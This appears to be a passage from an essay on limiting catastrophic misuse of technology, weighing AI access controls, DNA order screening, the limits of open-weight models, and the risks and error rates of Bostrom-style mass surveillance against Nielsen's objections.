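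Access controls reduce risk mainly by limiting the number of users, and screening out dangerous applicants adds much less. If one person in a million would use a tool to cause a disaster, there is a 63% chance that a million users include at least one such person. Cutting the number of users to 10,000 lowers that chance to 1%. Checks that also excluded half of the dangerous applicants would lower it only to 0.5%.

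Restricting access also has drawbacks. A tool for 10,000 specialists will reach large banks and famous laboratories before it reaches a rural hospital's only computer technician. Requiring users to have a job in security would keep out most of the young hackers British police have investigated, whose average age was 17, but also the talented teenagers the police are trying to steer towards legal work. A supervised tier for students could help those teenagers get access, if a teacher or competition organiser vouched for each of them.

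Before today's AI models existed, Bostrom proposed controls for biology similar to verified access. He suggested background checks and monitoring for staff in some types of laboratory, and licences to discourage people from altering organisms at home. Like identity checks, background checks miss a future attacker who has done nothing wrong yet, so monitoring people afterwards matters more than the check itself.

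### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies that make it. Most of this DNA goes into ordinary research, but some could be used to build part of a dangerous virus. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. If they find a match, they ask who the customer is and why they need the DNA.

The sequence comparison doesn't depend on motive. It stops a buyer with a clean record as readily as a known terrorist, provided the buyer has no legitimate reason to want the material. The questions about the customer are more like verified access, because a researcher who already works on the organism could answer them well and still misuse the delivery.

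False positives are also easier to handle here than in chat monitoring. A company that flags an order can hold the parcel, call the laboratory and ship a few days later if all is well, without anyone going to the customer's home. If companies handled a million orders a year and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them (both numbers are invented), they would have to make 1,000 calls, compared with the million reviews in the chatbot example.

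Screening protects people only if dangerous customers can't easily go elsewhere. Under a 2024 US government framework, researchers with federal funding had to buy from suppliers that screened orders, but privately funded buyers could use others. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Tying the rule to research grants leaves a gap for this kind of attacker, because a lone person with a private grudge doesn't have a grant to lose.

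Customers could also bypass suppliers by owning a machine that makes DNA. Bostrom would rather have a small number of closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service than let anybody buy such a machine. This would concentrate the checks where they do the most good. It would also give those companies a great deal of power over research, and their employees would have the most dangerous access.

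### Where access control stops

All of these controls require somebody who can refuse access, and nobody can do that once a developer has released an open-weight model. Users can remove its safeguards, the developer has no account to ban, and no record of the conversation exists unless the user keeps one.

How much this matters depends on how far such models trail the restricted ones. The best of them are now some months behind the best closed models.

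If that gap persists, a developer that restricts a new hacking skill gains months before a freely downloadable model has the same skill. That is enough time to repair many flaws, if defenders get the restricted model first and use it. But hospitals and town councils take longer than that to replace old software. For anyone who hasn't fixed their systems by then, the restriction will only have delayed the problem.

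The size of the gap between open and closed models doesn't show when a model becomes good enough for a particular attack. A thrill seeker only needs a model that can break into something interesting, and open models may already be good enough for that. Some tasks are so hard that even the best closed models fail at them, so the gap doesn't matter yet for those tasks.

Computing power is a partial obstacle. The largest open-weight models need far more than a home computer has, so many people who want to use one will rent a server or pay a company to run the model for them. These companies can check customers and watch for abuse, though an attacker can look for one that does neither. Cheaper hardware and smaller models will weaken this control.

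Patient attackers benefit most from open-weight models, because someone who has been planning for a year can wait for the next model to be released and download it. An attacker acting on an angry impulse will probably use whatever chatbot is already on their phone, where the safeguards and the staff who read flagged chats still have a chance of stopping them.

### Watching everyone

If governments can't keep people away from a dangerous technology, they could try to watch what people do with it. Bostrom argues that this may one day be necessary. Since threats don't deter everybody and nobody can take back an invention, a government would have to notice and stop each attempt to use a weapon of mass destruction that is easy to make. He calls this preventive policing, and thinks that in some scenarios it would have to be in place before the invention, because there might not be time to build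 it afterwards.

He illustrates this with an imagined "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device called a freedom tag and "freedom officers" monitor them. He presents it as an extreme measure for an extreme situation. He suggests that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions.

They probably would, but nobody knows whether the surveillance is necessary. Its drawbacks would begin immediately, while its benefit depends on an invention that may never be made.

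Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger seriously but is wary of mass surveillance as the remedy. He points to the record of the Stasi and the KGB, the secret police of East Germany and the Soviet Union, and wants people to be extremely hesitant about living under anything similar. A government that can see every preparation for mass murder can also see who is planning a strike, a protest or an opposition campaign, and it would be hard to stop it from looking.

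A surveillance system's errors are a problem even when the officials running it are honest. Suppose that 8,000 people in the world would use an easy weapon to cause a catastrophe, and that each of them tries once. If the system catches 99.9% of attempts, eight get through on average. If one success is enough for disaster, disaster is more than 99.9% likely. To cut the risk to 10%, the system would have to catch about 99.9987% of attempts. But if devastating civilisation took hundreds of successes, catching 99.9% of attempts would be enough. Surveillance is therefore least reliable when a single person could destroy everything, which is also the case that seems to justify it best.

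Bostrom would have to answer that acts are easier to see than motives. In his account, the success of surveillance depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether officials can tell them apart from harmless activity. Surveillance is therefore more likely to catch someone building a bomb, which may take weeks and require unusual materials, than someone typing a request into a computer, which takes seconds and looks like ordinary desk work.

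The people doing the surveillance could also be a threat. If one officer could watch 1,000 people, the world would need eight million officers. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, about eight of those officers would too, and they would have access to a system that watches everyone. The records would also tempt people outside the system. Doxbin's users published private addresses one at a time, but a stolen copy of the records would give them everybody's movements at once.

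Nielsen asks whether somebody could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing as much liberty as people have now. He was surprised at how little harm Apple, Google and the American intelligence services seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He also finds it encouraging that past systems had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try.

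The idea is worth developing, but the comparison with Apple is only partly reassuring, because Apple can't arrest anyone and a customer who objects can buy another phone. Guarantees also depend on the institutions that enforce them, and a system built under one government will still be running under the next. Ćirković's warning applies here too, since an oppressive enough system could create more of the people it is meant to catch.

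Smaller measures would be much easier to accept. Monitoring a few DNA companies and the staff of some laboratories would intrude on thousands of people instead of billions, and those people could avoid it by choosing other work. Bostrom also recommends such measures, but regards them as partial protection because they guard only against dangers people have already thought of.
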